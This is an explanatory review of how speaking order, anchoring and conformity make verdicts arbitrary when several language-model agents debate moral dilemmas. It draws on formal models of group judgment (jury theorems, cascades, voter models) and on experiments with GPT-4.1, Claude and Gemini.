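# Speaking order, anchoring and conformity when language models deliberate on moral questions

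## What model deliberation is and how its arbitrariness can be measured

In model deliberation, several instances of a language model discuss a question and settle on a joint answer. Researchers have mostly studied it as a way to improve accuracy on problems with a known solution, such as school mathematics. More recently, they have used it on moral questions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, note that people are already exploring multi-agent systems for arbitration, dispute resolution and mental health support.

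These moral questions have no answer key, but researchers can still test whether the same agents reach the same verdict when they discuss a case again or speak in a different order. If the verdict changes, it depends on something irrelevant to the moral question, and to that extent it is arbitrary. This is a problem for anyone who acts on the verdict, and a bigger one for anyone who hopes to learn from a simulated discussion what people would value on reflection.

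### Agents and how they discuss

An agent is one running instance of a language model that takes part in a discussion. Agents may run on the same model or on different ones. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one in a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. If the instructions ask for the verdict before the reasons, one or two tokens fix the verdict before the model writes any explanation.

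Agents share no memory. A controlling program sends each agent the instructions and the case, collects the answers and pastes them into the prompts for the next turn, so agents interact only through text in their prompts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had agents debate 1,000 contested dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. A verdict is an agent's or group's answer to the moral question. In this study there were five possible verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. Each agent explained its verdict in up to two paragraphs. The debate ended as soon as the agents agreed, or after four rounds. Sachdeva and van Nuenen instructed the agents to prioritize the correct verdict over consensus.

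Other designs replace the fixed set of verdicts with a scale. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had two or three copies of one model discuss a dilemma for six rounds and rate the moral acceptability of an act from 1 to 7. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating, which could differ from the one it gave the group.

### One case under three procedures

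In an invented case, Nora lends her brother 400 euros for his rent, and he asks her to keep the loan secret. A week later she finds out that he has bought a festival ticket, and she tells their parents about the loan. Three agents, A, B and C, must answer whether telling them was "wrong" or "not wrong". Asked alone, A would answer "wrong" because Nora broke a confidence, while B and C would answer "not wrong" because her brother misused the money. B would favour that answer only narrowly.

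In an independent vote, the agents answer without seeing one another's answers, and the program counts them. The result is two to one for "not wrong".

Synchronous debate begins the same way, because all agents answer at once in each round and see the others' answers only afterwards. In round two, A sees two answers that oppose its own and switches. B and C each see one answer for each verdict and repeat their own. The group is now unanimous for "not wrong". When agents answer simultaneously, two that each give way to the other will swap verdicts and still disagree.

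In round-robin debate the agents speak in turn, and each sees everything said before. If A opens, B reads A's argument about the broken confidence before giving its own answer, and this is enough to persuade B to answer "wrong". C then sees two "wrong" answers and agrees, so the debate ends after one round with a unanimous "wrong". If C opens and A comes last, B has no reason to switch from "not wrong", A goes along with the other two, and the group unanimously answers "not wrong".

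Nora's conduct and the agents' leanings are the same in both round-robin debates, so the group's verdict changed because a different agent spoke first. This is a first-speaker effect. It results from anchoring, the influence of an early stated position on what agents say later. C's move to join A and B is conformity, a shift towards a verdict because other agents have stated it. B and C showed inertia in the synchronous debate by repeating their own earlier verdicts. B's move after A's opening is harder to classify, because B may have conformed or may have found a good argument in A's message, and a tally of verdicts would be the same in both cases.

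### Why discussion might help, and why it might not

People expect discussion to help because agents can test one another's reasons and because combining several answers should cancel out individual slips. But a vote can cancel slips without any discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a single agent, a majority vote and several forms of debate on seven benchmarks. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the single agent averaged 72% correct, the best of nine debate set-ups 74%, and a vote among five copies without debate 77%. Those questions had reference answers. On a moral question, a vote can cancel random variation between the copies' answers, but no number of votes will remove a lean that every copy shares.

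Cancelling also requires the answers to be independent. Once a later speaker has read the earlier answers, its own is no longer independent, and three matching verdicts may carry little more information than one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the failures in records of agents working together. In 1,053 of the 2,677 records with a flawed group decision, agents agreed because others did, without checking for themselves. In 571, an early answer or a dominant advocate set the group's course, and later rounds did not change it.

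Discussion also doesn't guarantee that agents weigh all the reasons. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, divided the facts of dilemmas from the same Reddit forum among agents and tracked which facts survived the discussion. After three rounds, groups of GPT-4.1 agents had lost between 54% and 65% of the facts critical to the judgment, depending on which agents could read which others' messages, while groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents had lost about 22%. So when a group agrees, it may have combined its evidence or lost the facts that stood in the way of agreement.

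### Chance, protocol and wording

When the same agents discuss the same text in the same order and reach a different verdict, the difference comes from sampling chance. Single models also vary this way on moral questions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that four models changed their verdict across three runs on 4% to 13% of dilemmas. The rate depends heavily on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on it if at least nine answers matched. Small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperature, while three models about ten times larger were consistent on 87% to 99% across all the temperatures tried.

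Setting the temperature to zero does not remove chance in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to server load. A commercial service processes many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks.

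Order and protocol cover everything the designer of the discussion chooses: who speaks when, whether agents answer together or in turn, how many rounds they have, when the debate stops, and how much of the earlier talk stays in the prompt. Some of these choices may have good reasons, but none of them is a fact about Nora.

Small differences in wording are the remaining source of arbitrariness. Two descriptions of a case can contain the same facts and options and still lead a model to different verdicts. To separate this effect from chance, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran a committee of five agents on their own hardware, always took the most probable token, and fixed every other setting until exact reruns came out identical. They then gave the committee 20 hand-screened versions of each policy scenario: the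 original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes. The committee's final decision often changed, and only the differences in wording or formatting could have caused this.

In a discussion, these sources interact. The opening message is partly a matter of chance, and in a round-robin debate it goes into every later prompt, so an unlikely draw by the first speaker can affect the outcome much more than it would in a vote. This is called path dependence, meaning that the same agents and the same question lead to different outcomes depending on the order or early course of the discussion. It also makes experiments easy to misread. If one debate with A first ends in "wrong" and one with C first ends in "not wrong", either the order or the random draws may be responsible, and separating the two effects requires several runs of each order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each of their debates once.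 Their averages over 1,000 dilemmas are probably sound, but as they acknowledge, the debate on any single dilemma could have ended differently on a second run.

A systematic shift pushes every run in the same direction, which distinguishes it from arbitrariness. Keshmirian and colleagues found such a shift in all six models they tested. In dilemmas where someone must directly harm one person to benefit others, copies of a model rated the harm as more acceptable after a group discussion than the same model did alone, though GPT-4.1 showed this clearly only in groups of three. Such a shift may be objectionable because it biases the group, but rerunning the discussion will not reveal that bias.

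### Agreement within a run and between runs

Agents can agree unanimously every time they discuss a case and still reach different verdicts from one discussion to the next. Suppose that the three agents discuss Nora's case ten times from scratch, and that every run ends unanimously, six times with "wrong" and four times with "not wrong". Agreement within runs is 100%. Between-run agreement is the share of pairs of runs on one case that end in the same verdict. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 15 match on "wrong" and 6 match on "not wrong", so between-run agreement is 21 of 45, or 47%. Deciding each run by a fair coin toss would give 50% on average.

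The measure comes from research on automated classification. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple statistical models on different samples of the same data about reoffending. For one person all 100 made the same prediction. For another they split down the middle, so that the prediction depended on which of the models an authority happened to use. The paper's measure of self-consistency, for n runs of which a end one way and b the other, is 1 − 2ab / (n(n − 1)). For ten runs it takes these values:

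| Split of ten runs | Matching pairs out of 45 | Between-run agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 45 | 100% |
| 9–1 | 36 | 80% |
| 8–2 | 29 | 64% |
| 7–3 | 24 | 53% |
| 6–4 | 21 | 47% |
| 5–5 | 20 | 44% |

This score falls faster than a simple majority count, since a single dissenting run out of ten lowers it by 20 points. Its minimum depends on the number of possible verdicts. With five verdicts, as in the Reddit experiments, ten evenly spread runs would agree in only 5 of 45 pairs, or 11%, so a score of 47% is further above the minimum there than in a yes-or-no case. Where agents give ratings or weigh several options, researchers can measure the distance between runs instead of checking whether they match. Shimao and colleagues did this by averaging the agents' preferences in each run and measuring how far apart every pair of runs was.

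Between-run agreement can be high even when the agents disagree with one another. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) put a simulated jury through 18 runs, three in each of six configurations, and 17 ended in a hung jury. In five configurations all three runs hung, so between-run agreement was 100% even though the jurors never reached a common verdict. High agreement also doesn't show that a verdict is right, because, as Cooper and colleagues note, a process can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Copies of one model may return the same verdict every time simply because they share a model default, the verdict that the model tends to give when asked alone.

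For these reasons, the useful comparison is between a single model, an independent vote and a deliberating group, each run repeatedly on the same cases. The cases must match because contested dilemmas produce less agreement than easy ones under any procedure. The vote must come from agents that haven't been told about a debate, because debate instructions alone can change a model's verdicts. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when it judged alone. The share was about 51% in the opening round of a synchronous debate, when the model had different instructions but had not yet seen any other answer.

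Leaving out the majority vote as a comparison would make the group's discussion look more useful than it is. If a model answers "wrong" in Nora's case with a probability of 80%, two runs of the single model will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A majority vote among three independent copies returns "wrong" with a probability of about 90%, which raises the expected agreement between runs to 81% without any discussion. If the same three copies instead hold a round-robin debate in which the later speakers always follow the first, every run ends unanimously, but agreement between runs falls back to 68% because the first speaker's answer decides the verdict. A discussion in which the same argument prevailed regardless of who raised it could exceed 81%.

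## What theories of group judgment predict

Economists, philosophers and sociologists built mathematical models of group judgment long before language models existed. Their theories differ mainly in what each member adopts from the others, which largely determines how often two runs of the same discussion should match.

To compare the predictions, suppose a question has two possible verdicts, A and B, and each agent judging alone has a 70% chance of answering A. Two runs of a single agent then match 58% of the time. A group procedure makes the verdict less arbitrary only if two runs of the procedure match more often than that.

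### Independent votes and the jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns majority votes between a correct and an incorrect alternative. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021), every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability exceeds one half. The voters' successes are also independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the probability of a correct majority increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%.

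The same arithmetic applies if "correct" only means "the verdict that each agent is more likely to choose". The theorem then gives the probability that a vote returns that verdict, from which we can calculate how often two runs agree. The table shows how often two independent votes match when each agent has a 60%, 70% or 90% chance of choosing A.

| Number of agents | 60% favour A | 70% favour A | 90% favour A |
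|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 54% | 66% | 95% |
| 5 | 57% | 73% | 98% |
| 11 | 63% | 86% | over 99% |
| 101 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

Adding agents to a vote reduces arbitrariness slowly on closely contested questions, where arbitrariness is worst. If each agent is equally likely to choose either side, two group votes on the same question will agree half the time, however many agents take part.

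Independence is the harder condition to meet, because votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another. Jurors hear the same witnesses and share a language and a legal culture. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence condition overlooks this shared evidence, which links the facts of the crime to the jurors' votes. If the evidence is misleading, jurors tend to make the same mistake.

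*Jury Theorems* gives a version of the theorem that allows for common causes that influence the votes. This version assumes that votes are independent only once those causes are held fixed, and that some circumstances mislead most voters. A very large group is then right in the cases where the circumstances favour the truth, and in half of the cases where they favour neither side.

This version fits copies of one model well. Their common causes include the model's weights and the wording of the case, and once these are fixed, separately sampled answers are independent. A majority vote among a great many copies will therefore almost always return the model's most common answer to that case. If that answer is right on 80% of cases, the vote will be right on about 80% of them and will return the same wrong verdict almost every time on the other 20%.

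### Informational cascades

In a round-robin debate the agents do see one another's verdicts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how people who decide in turn can end up ignoring what they know themselves. A cascade begins when a person's decision no longer depends on that person's own information. For example, a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected a paper may sensibly give those rejections more weight than a favourable first impression. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently modelled herd behaviour in the same way.

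Suppose that agents speak in turn and see only the earlier verdicts. Each gives an earlier verdict as much weight as its own leaning, and follows its own leaning in a tie. The first agent states its leaning. The second does too, because disagreeing with the first only produces a tie. If both answer A, a third agent that leans to B is outweighed by two to one and answers A. It would also have answered A if it had leaned that way, so the fourth agent learns nothing new from its verdict. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and everyone who follows also answers A. If the first two agents disagree, their verdicts cancel and the third is in the same position as the first.

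If each agent has a 70% chance of favouring A, the first two speakers both choose A 49% of the time, both choose B 9% of the time and split 42% of the time. A split restarts the process, so cascades on A and B occur in a ratio of 49 to 9, and about 15.5% of long sequences end in a cascade on B. Adding agents barely changes this, because a cascade has started by the fourth speaker in 82% of runs and by the tenth in 99%. When eleven agents vote independently, the majority chooses B in only 7.8% of runs.

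Between-run agreement is 74% for the cascade and 86% for the vote of eleven. Even a cascade of a hundred agents is only about as repeatable as an independent vote of five. Agreement is lower if a speaker with evenly balanced information flips a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed, because the second speaker's decision is then less informative. Under that rule, their formula gives 24.7% of long sequences locking on B, and agreement falls to 63%, below that of a vote of three.

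The model also predicts a large first-speaker effect. When agents follow their own leaning in a tie, the group ends on A in 95% of runs if the opening verdict is A and in 59% if it is B. In a vote of eleven, changing any one agent's verdict from A to B lowers the probability of A from 95% to 85%.

Agents in a debate usually give reasons as well as verdicts, which could prevent a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see their predecessors' private information. In that second model, contrary evidence keeps accumulating, and enough of it reverses the group. But an agent that has followed a cascade against its original leaning is likely to write reasons for the verdict it adopted and leave that leaning out. Reasons therefore help only if they include the considerations against the group's verdict.

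Cascades are also fragile. Everyone after the first few speakers adds no information, so a long run of matching verdicts reflects very little, and one new piece of public evidence can overturn it. A unanimous verdict from ten agents who spoke in turn could therefore change after a single new argument, because it rests on much less information than a majority of ten independent votes.

### Copying without bias

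Unlike agents in a cascade, who have a sensible reason to follow the others, agents in the simplest model of copying have no reason to. At each step, a random agent adopts the current verdict of another random agent. Probabilists call this the voter model.

Suppose three of five agents hold A and two hold B, and at each step a randomly chosen agent copies one of the other four. The number of A's falls if the chosen agent holds A (3/5) and copies one of the two B's (2/4), which has a probability of 30%. The number rises if the agent holds B (2/5) and copies one of the three A's (3/4), which also has a probability of 30%. A rise and a fall are equally likely at every other split too, so the expected number of A's stays at three. Copying stops only when all five agents agree. For the average to stay at three, 60% of runs must end with five A's and 40% with none.

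Every run therefore ends unanimously, after an average of about twelve acts of copying, but 40% of runs end on the minority's verdict. Two runs that start from the same split match only 52% of the time, whereas a majority vote on that split returns A every time. If the opening verdicts are also random, with a 70% probability of A for each agent, copying ends on A in 70% of runs. Two runs then match 58% of the time, the same rate as for a single agent. A majority vote among the same five agents would raise that rate to 73%.

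The result changes if one verdict is more persuasive. Suppose that an agent meeting a different verdict is twice as likely to switch from B to A as from A to B. If two agents start with A and three with B, the group ends on A in 77% of runs. From random openings, it ends on A in 91% of runs, and between-run agreement is 84%, compared with 73% for the vote. An advantage of about 1.45 to 1 is enough to match the vote's agreement. Physicists who model large populations of agents use an equation that also separates conformity from bias.

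The voter model doesn't specify why one verdict would be more persuasive than another. That verdict may have better arguments behind it, or the agents may tend to adopt whichever verdict assigns more blame. Agreement between runs would rise in either case.

### Debate as a martingale

A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The number of A's in the voter model is one example. Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's belief in an answer can also be a martingale during a synchronous debate, and they use this to explain why debate did no better than a vote in most of their tests.

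In their model, an agent holds a positive weight for each possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 7 on A and 3 on B. If two answer A and three answer B in the first round, each agent's weights become 9 and 6, and its probability of answering A falls from 70% to 60%. If all five answer A, the weights become 12 and 3, and the probability rises to 80%. The expected probability after the first round is still 70%.

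The smaller the starting weights, the further a single run can move the agents from their starting probability. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the agents also begin at 70%, but a first round with two A's and three B's lowers them to 45%. A vote held before any debate has an 84% chance of choosing A. After one round of debate, this chance falls to 83% with the heavy starting weights and 78% with the light ones, and between-run agreement falls from 73% to 71% and 66% respectively. Each agent is still as likely to answer A on average, but debate makes the agents lean the same way within a run, so less of the random variation in their answers cancels out in a vote.

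Choi and colleagues relate their model to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Early draws matter most because they change the odds of all later ones. The urn also illustrates a round-robin debate in which every agent updates after each speaker. With starting weights of 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B, the second speaker has an 85% chance of answering A if the first answered A, and a 35% chance if the first answered B. With weights of 7 and 3, those chances are 73% and 64%.

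The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it can see, including itself. This holds if all agents start with the same weights and see one another, if no agent sees any other, or if the group consists of isolated cliques of identical agents. More importantly, the update rule counts answers and ignores explanations. In such a model, an agent adds 1 to A whether it reads a decisive argument for A or a bare assertion of it. The proof therefore shows what follows if arguments have no effect of their own, and experiments have to establish whether that is true.

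The paper's evidence on this point is mixed. Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed about the same from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But on arithmetic problems, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached 99% accuracy by voting alone and only 67% when they voted after three rounds of debate in which all saw one another's responses. A single copy averaged 81%. The fall below that level suggests that, on those problems, debate biased the agents towards wrong answers rather than leading them to copy one another without bias.

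### Averaging opinions

On a rating scale, agents can move part of the way towards one another. In the model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each agent repeatedly moves a fixed fraction of the distance towards its neighbours' opinions:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε Σ_j (x_j(k) − x_i(k))

Here x_i(k) is agent i's opinion in round k, the sum runs over the agents it can see, and ε sets the size of the step. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds inertia by giving every agent's initial opinion a permanent weight:

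x_i(k+1) = λ [x_i(k) + ε Σ_j (x_j(k) − x_i(k))] + (1 − λ) x_i(0)

If ε is small enough, both formulas produce a weighted average of existing opinions, with no negative weights. Such an average cannot fall outside the range of the opinions it combines, so opinions stay within the initial range in every round. If three agents rate an act 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, DeGroot's rule with equal weights brings all three to 4. If each agent instead gives half the weight to the group's average and half to its own initial rating, they settle at 3, 4 and 5.

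If all agents have equal weight, discussion produces the average of their initial ratings. When a single agent's rating varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of three agents' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.58 points, with or without discussion. Unequal influence makes the result less stable. If one agent carries 60% of the weight and the other two carry 20% each, the standard deviation is 0.66 points.

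Speaking in turn creates such an inequality. Suppose each agent after the first states the midpoint between its own rating and the average of what it has heard. If agents with ratings of 6, 4 and 2 speak in that order, they state 6, 5 and 3.75, which average 4.9. In the reverse order they state 2, 3 and 4.25, which average 3.1. The group finds the act acceptable in one order and unacceptable in the other, although every statement lies within the initial range.

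Equal averaging also leaves the expected group rating unchanged, so it cannot explain why discussion made agents more accepting of harm in Keshmirian and colleagues' study.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested directly whether opinions stay within the range of the initial ones. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their five most likely answers. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. Each of the three models tested discussed all ten cases three times. In 77% of discussions with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the range of the initial opinions. In one discussion it climbed from 60% to 93%. The same happened in 23% of discussions with Qwen3-32B and 27%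 with gpt-oss-20b.

The paper explains this by adding a further pull to DeGroot's rule, towards a fixed point that the agents never state:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) − α Σ_j (x_i(k) − x_j(k)) − β_i (x_i(k) − b_i)

The hidden anchor b_i is an internal belief attributed to the agent, and β_i is the strength of its pull. Unlike anchoring by an early speaker, this pull doesn't depend on what anyone has said. The hidden anchor is closer to a model default, although the fitted anchors for Llama mostly lay well outside the agents' opening opinions.

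Pokharel and Dantu checked that the anchor was more than a flexible curve fit by estimating it from two discussions of a case and predicting the third. For Llama, the full model explained on average 44% of the variation in the agents' round-by-round changes, compared with about 5% for the two averaging models. For Qwen, the full model did no better than the averaging models, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The positive result therefore depends on one language model and one kind of task. Another possible explanation for opinions that leave the range is that an agent that is 60% confident becomes more confident on learning that others agree. That would be reasonable if the others had independent evidence, which copies that have read the same symptoms lack.

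The two explanations of inertia predict different results across repeated runs. If every run has the same hidden anchor, further discussion should bring the runs closer together, regardless of who spoke first. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each run continues to be influenced by its own random opening, so longer discussion removes only part of the differences between runs.

### Anchoring to the current proposal

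A group can also work on one shared proposal, as people do when they amend a draft. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, model this process for human participants. The proposal is a point between 0 and 1, and every participant has an ideal point on the same scale. In each round, two random participants see the current proposal O, shift their stated positions towards it, and bargain over a replacement. If their ideal points are U and V, the new proposal is

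(1 − λ) × median(U, V, O) + λ × O

where λ, from 0 up to but not including 1, is the strength of anchoring. Suppose that the proposal stands at 0.2 and the participants would prefer 0.6 and 0.9. Without anchoring they move it to 0.6, and with λ = 0.5 only to 0.4.

The sequence of proposals forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Tu and Goel prove that for any population and any λ below 1, the proposal's distribution converges to the same form wherever the process began, though stronger anchoring can greatly delay this. Their proof compares two discussions that start at different points but draw the same participants. The expected gap between them shrinks each round to at most (1 + λ)/2 of its previous size. If they started at opposite ends of the scale, the expected gap is still at least λᵗ after t rounds, which is at least 0.656 after four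 rounds with λ = 0.9. The distribution of proposals comes within 0.05 of its long-run form in at most 5 rounds without anchoring, but takes between 22 and 59 rounds with λ = 0.9.

Anchoring stabilises the proposal in the long run. Each pair moves the proposal only a little, so it stays close to a point where pushes in either direction balance. When ideal points are spread evenly over the scale, the proposal's long-run standard deviation around the middle is about 0.19 without anchoring. Tu and Goel's bound implies that it is at most 0.05 with λ = 0.9. Stronger anchoring also never increases the average distance between the proposal and people's ideal points, though in the worst population it does not reduce that distance either.

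Agreement between runs therefore depends on how long the discussion lasts. When anchoring is strong, short discussions reflect their openings, while long ones resemble one another. Debates among language models usually last only a few rounds. The same few agents also speak throughout, whereas the theorem relies on fresh random pairs from a whole population. The slow loss of the opening's influence is thus the more relevant prediction for these debates.

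### The order of the questions

When a group has to settle several linked questions, the order in which it takes them up can determine the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2004) studied decisions in which earlier conclusions constrain later ones. In the working-paper version, List (2002) calls the procedure "priority-to-the-past", in which the group considers one proposition at a time. If the propositions it has already accepted logically settle the new one, the group accepts what follows from them. Otherwise it decides by its own view of the new proposition, such as the majority view.

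His starting point is a court of three judges, and the same structure can arise in Nora's case. Suppose all three agents agree that telling her parents was wrong exactly if her promise still bound her and nothing else justified telling them. Their views are as follows:

| | The promise still bound her | Nothing else justified telling | Telling was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
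| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the group decides on the two reasons first, majorities accept both, and the verdict "wrong" follows although two of the three agents reject it. If the group decides on the verdict first, it answers "not wrong". It then accepts that the promise still bound Nora, so it must conclude that something else justified telling, although two agents deny this. Of the six possible orders, two end in "wrong" and four in "not wrong". If the order is random, two runs reach the same verdict 56% of the time. If the designer fixes the order, every run reaches the same verdict, but the designer's choice of order has determined it.

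Each agent's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. List proved that different orders can produce contradictory outcomes if and only if the views being followed are jointly inconsistent. He also proved that no method of combining views can always prevent order from mattering if the method treats all members equally, allows them any consistent set of views and decides every proposition. The ways to prevent this are to require special support for a decision, let one member decide, or restrict the range of disagreement. Otherwise, whoever controls the agenda can influence the result.

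In a round-robin debate, the opening speaker often sets that agenda by choosing which consideration to discuss, so a first-speaker effect could arise without any conformity. Gold and List's *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004) uses the same model to explain why one person may choose differently when the same problem is presented in another way. A language model with conflicting inclinations on linked propositions could likewise reach opposite verdicts, depending on which consideration it writes down first.

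### Copies of one model

The jury theorem and the cascade model concern people who have different information. Copies of one model that read the same case have no private evidence about it, and their leanings differ only because of random sampling. If two copies answer A, that is evidence about the model's default answer but adds no new information about Nora. Following them may be a reasonable way for another copy to find the default, but it cannot correct the default if it is wrong.

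For the same reason, copies of a model have less to gain from talking. *Jury Theorems* describes deliberation as sharing sources, which can make each member more competent while making their judgments more alike. Groups whose members already know the same things and reason the same way gain little. Copies have something to share if the designer gives them different facts, as Wan and colleagues did, or if random sampling leads them to notice different considerations.

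The cascade model also assumes that each speaker has a leaning before it hears the others. A later agent in a round-robin debate usually produces no verdict until it has read the earlier messages, so it may have no leaning of its own to weigh against them. It could then follow a single earlier verdict, instead of needing two that oppose its leaning. If all agents do so, agreement between runs drops from 74% to 58%, the same as for a single agent.

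Copies of the same model satisfy the martingale theorem's requirement of identical starting beliefs, at least until different roles or speaking positions make their beliefs diverge. Mixed groups often won't, because some models hold to their verdicts more firmly than others. In the voter model, one agent that never adopts another's verdict eventually brings everyone else to its own. Runs then agree exactly as often as that agent gives the same verdict from run to run, and the other members don't affect the final verdict.

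### Error without an agreed answer

Condorcet's theorem applies only if some fact makes one alternative correct. Philosophers dispute whether such facts exist for moral questions and what they would consist of. *Jury Theorems* points out that these facts don't have to be independent of human beings. A standard that a society has constructed would be enough, provided that it exists before the group decides. But if the right verdict is by definition whatever the deliberation produces, the theorem doesn't apply, because the group cannot be wrong.

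Error can also mean departure from a standard that researchers can observe. One such standard is the verdict most people reach, though people may be mistaken or divided. For copies of one model, researchers can instead use the verdict that a very large number of copies would reach by voting independently. The 15.5% of cascades that lock on B are errors in this sense because they contradict the agents' own lean. Researchers can identify these errors without a moral theory if they have enough separate samples to establish which way the agents lean.

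This standard would wrongly penalize a discussion that improved on the agents' first thoughts. A minority verdict may win because its supporters noticed something the others had missed. Repeated runs can help distinguish this from chance. If copying is unbiased, a verdict that two of five agents hold at the start should win about 40% of the time. A verdict backed by a strong argument should win more often than its initial share in every speaking order, as long as someone states the argument.

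## Experiments that vary speaking order in moral debates

To find out whether a verdict wins in every speaking order, researchers have to give the same agents the same cases in each order. On moral questions, only Sachdeva and van Nuenen appear to have done this on a large scale. Their study first appeared in October 2025 as *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, and they later retitled it. A shorter version went to a workshop as *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*.

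The agents ran on GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, all at temperature 1. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 Reddit posts from the first three months of 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Each pair of models debated every dilemma once synchronously and once in each of the two speaking orders. All three models also debated every dilemma together in each of the six possible orders. These debates number 15,000, and variations with other instructions and models bring the total above 30,000.

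### When the agents answer together

In the synchronous debates, the two agents usually agreed in the first round, before either had read a word from the other.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Agreed later | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% |

(The published figures for the last pair add up to 103%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

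GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict when the agents disagreed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen define the change-of-verdict rate as the share of dilemmas in which a model abandons its first-round verdict, whether or not the debate ends in agreement. GPT-4.1's rate was 3.1% against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. It changed its verdict in only six debates with Gemini, although the two models initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Claude's rate was 28.2% against GPT-4.1 and 34.1% against Gemini. Gemini's was 41.2% against GPT-4.1 and 33.3% against Claude.

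This matters for the final verdicts because the models start from different defaults. In the first round, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini did so in 51% to 56%. Gemini blamed only the poster in about a third of cases, far more often than the other two. After debates with GPT-4.1, the group's verdicts resembled GPT-4.1's own, though somewhat fewer blamed only the other party. Claude's most common change in those debates was from blaming both sides to blaming only the other party, while Gemini's was from blaming the poster to blaming only the other party.

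The voter model predicts this outcome when one agent never copies and the rest do. Synchronous debate removes the advantage of speaking first but not the advantage of rarely changing verdict, and on this evidence that advantage depends on which language model is debating rather than on which argument is better. Every model held out most often on the verdicts that it gave most often anyway. This suggests that GPT-4.1 was simply keeping to its usual verdicts, although it could in principle have been right in nearly all of its 464 disagreements with Gemini.

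### When the agents speak in turn

In round-robin debate, GPT-4.1 became one of the two most compliant models. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude opened and GPT-4.1 answered, compared with 40% when the order was reversed. The table compares these figures with how often the same models agreed when neither could see the other's answer.

| Order | First-round agreement, answering together | First-round agreement, speaking in turn |
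|---|---|---|
| Claude, then GPT-4.1 | 66% | nearly 90% |
| GPT-4.1, then Claude | 66% | 40% |
| Claude, then Gemini | 53% | about 90% |
| GPT-4.1, then Gemini | 54% | about 90% |

The models would have agreed on some dilemmas without any influence, so the rise in agreement is more informative than the 90% rate itself. Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 34% of dilemmas when they answered at the same time. When GPT-4.1 read Claude's answer before giving its own, about 70% of that disagreement disappeared. When Gemini answered second, nearly 80% of its disagreement with the other model disappeared, whichever model answered first.

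Claude's 40% agreement rate when speaking second is harder to explain. If Claude had ignored GPT-4.1's opening message, it would still have agreed with it about two times in three, as in the synchronous debates, so indifference to the message does not explain the lower rate. Perhaps reading an argument prompts Claude to look for flaws in it. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told each agent whether it would speak first or second, and that alone might shift either model's verdict.

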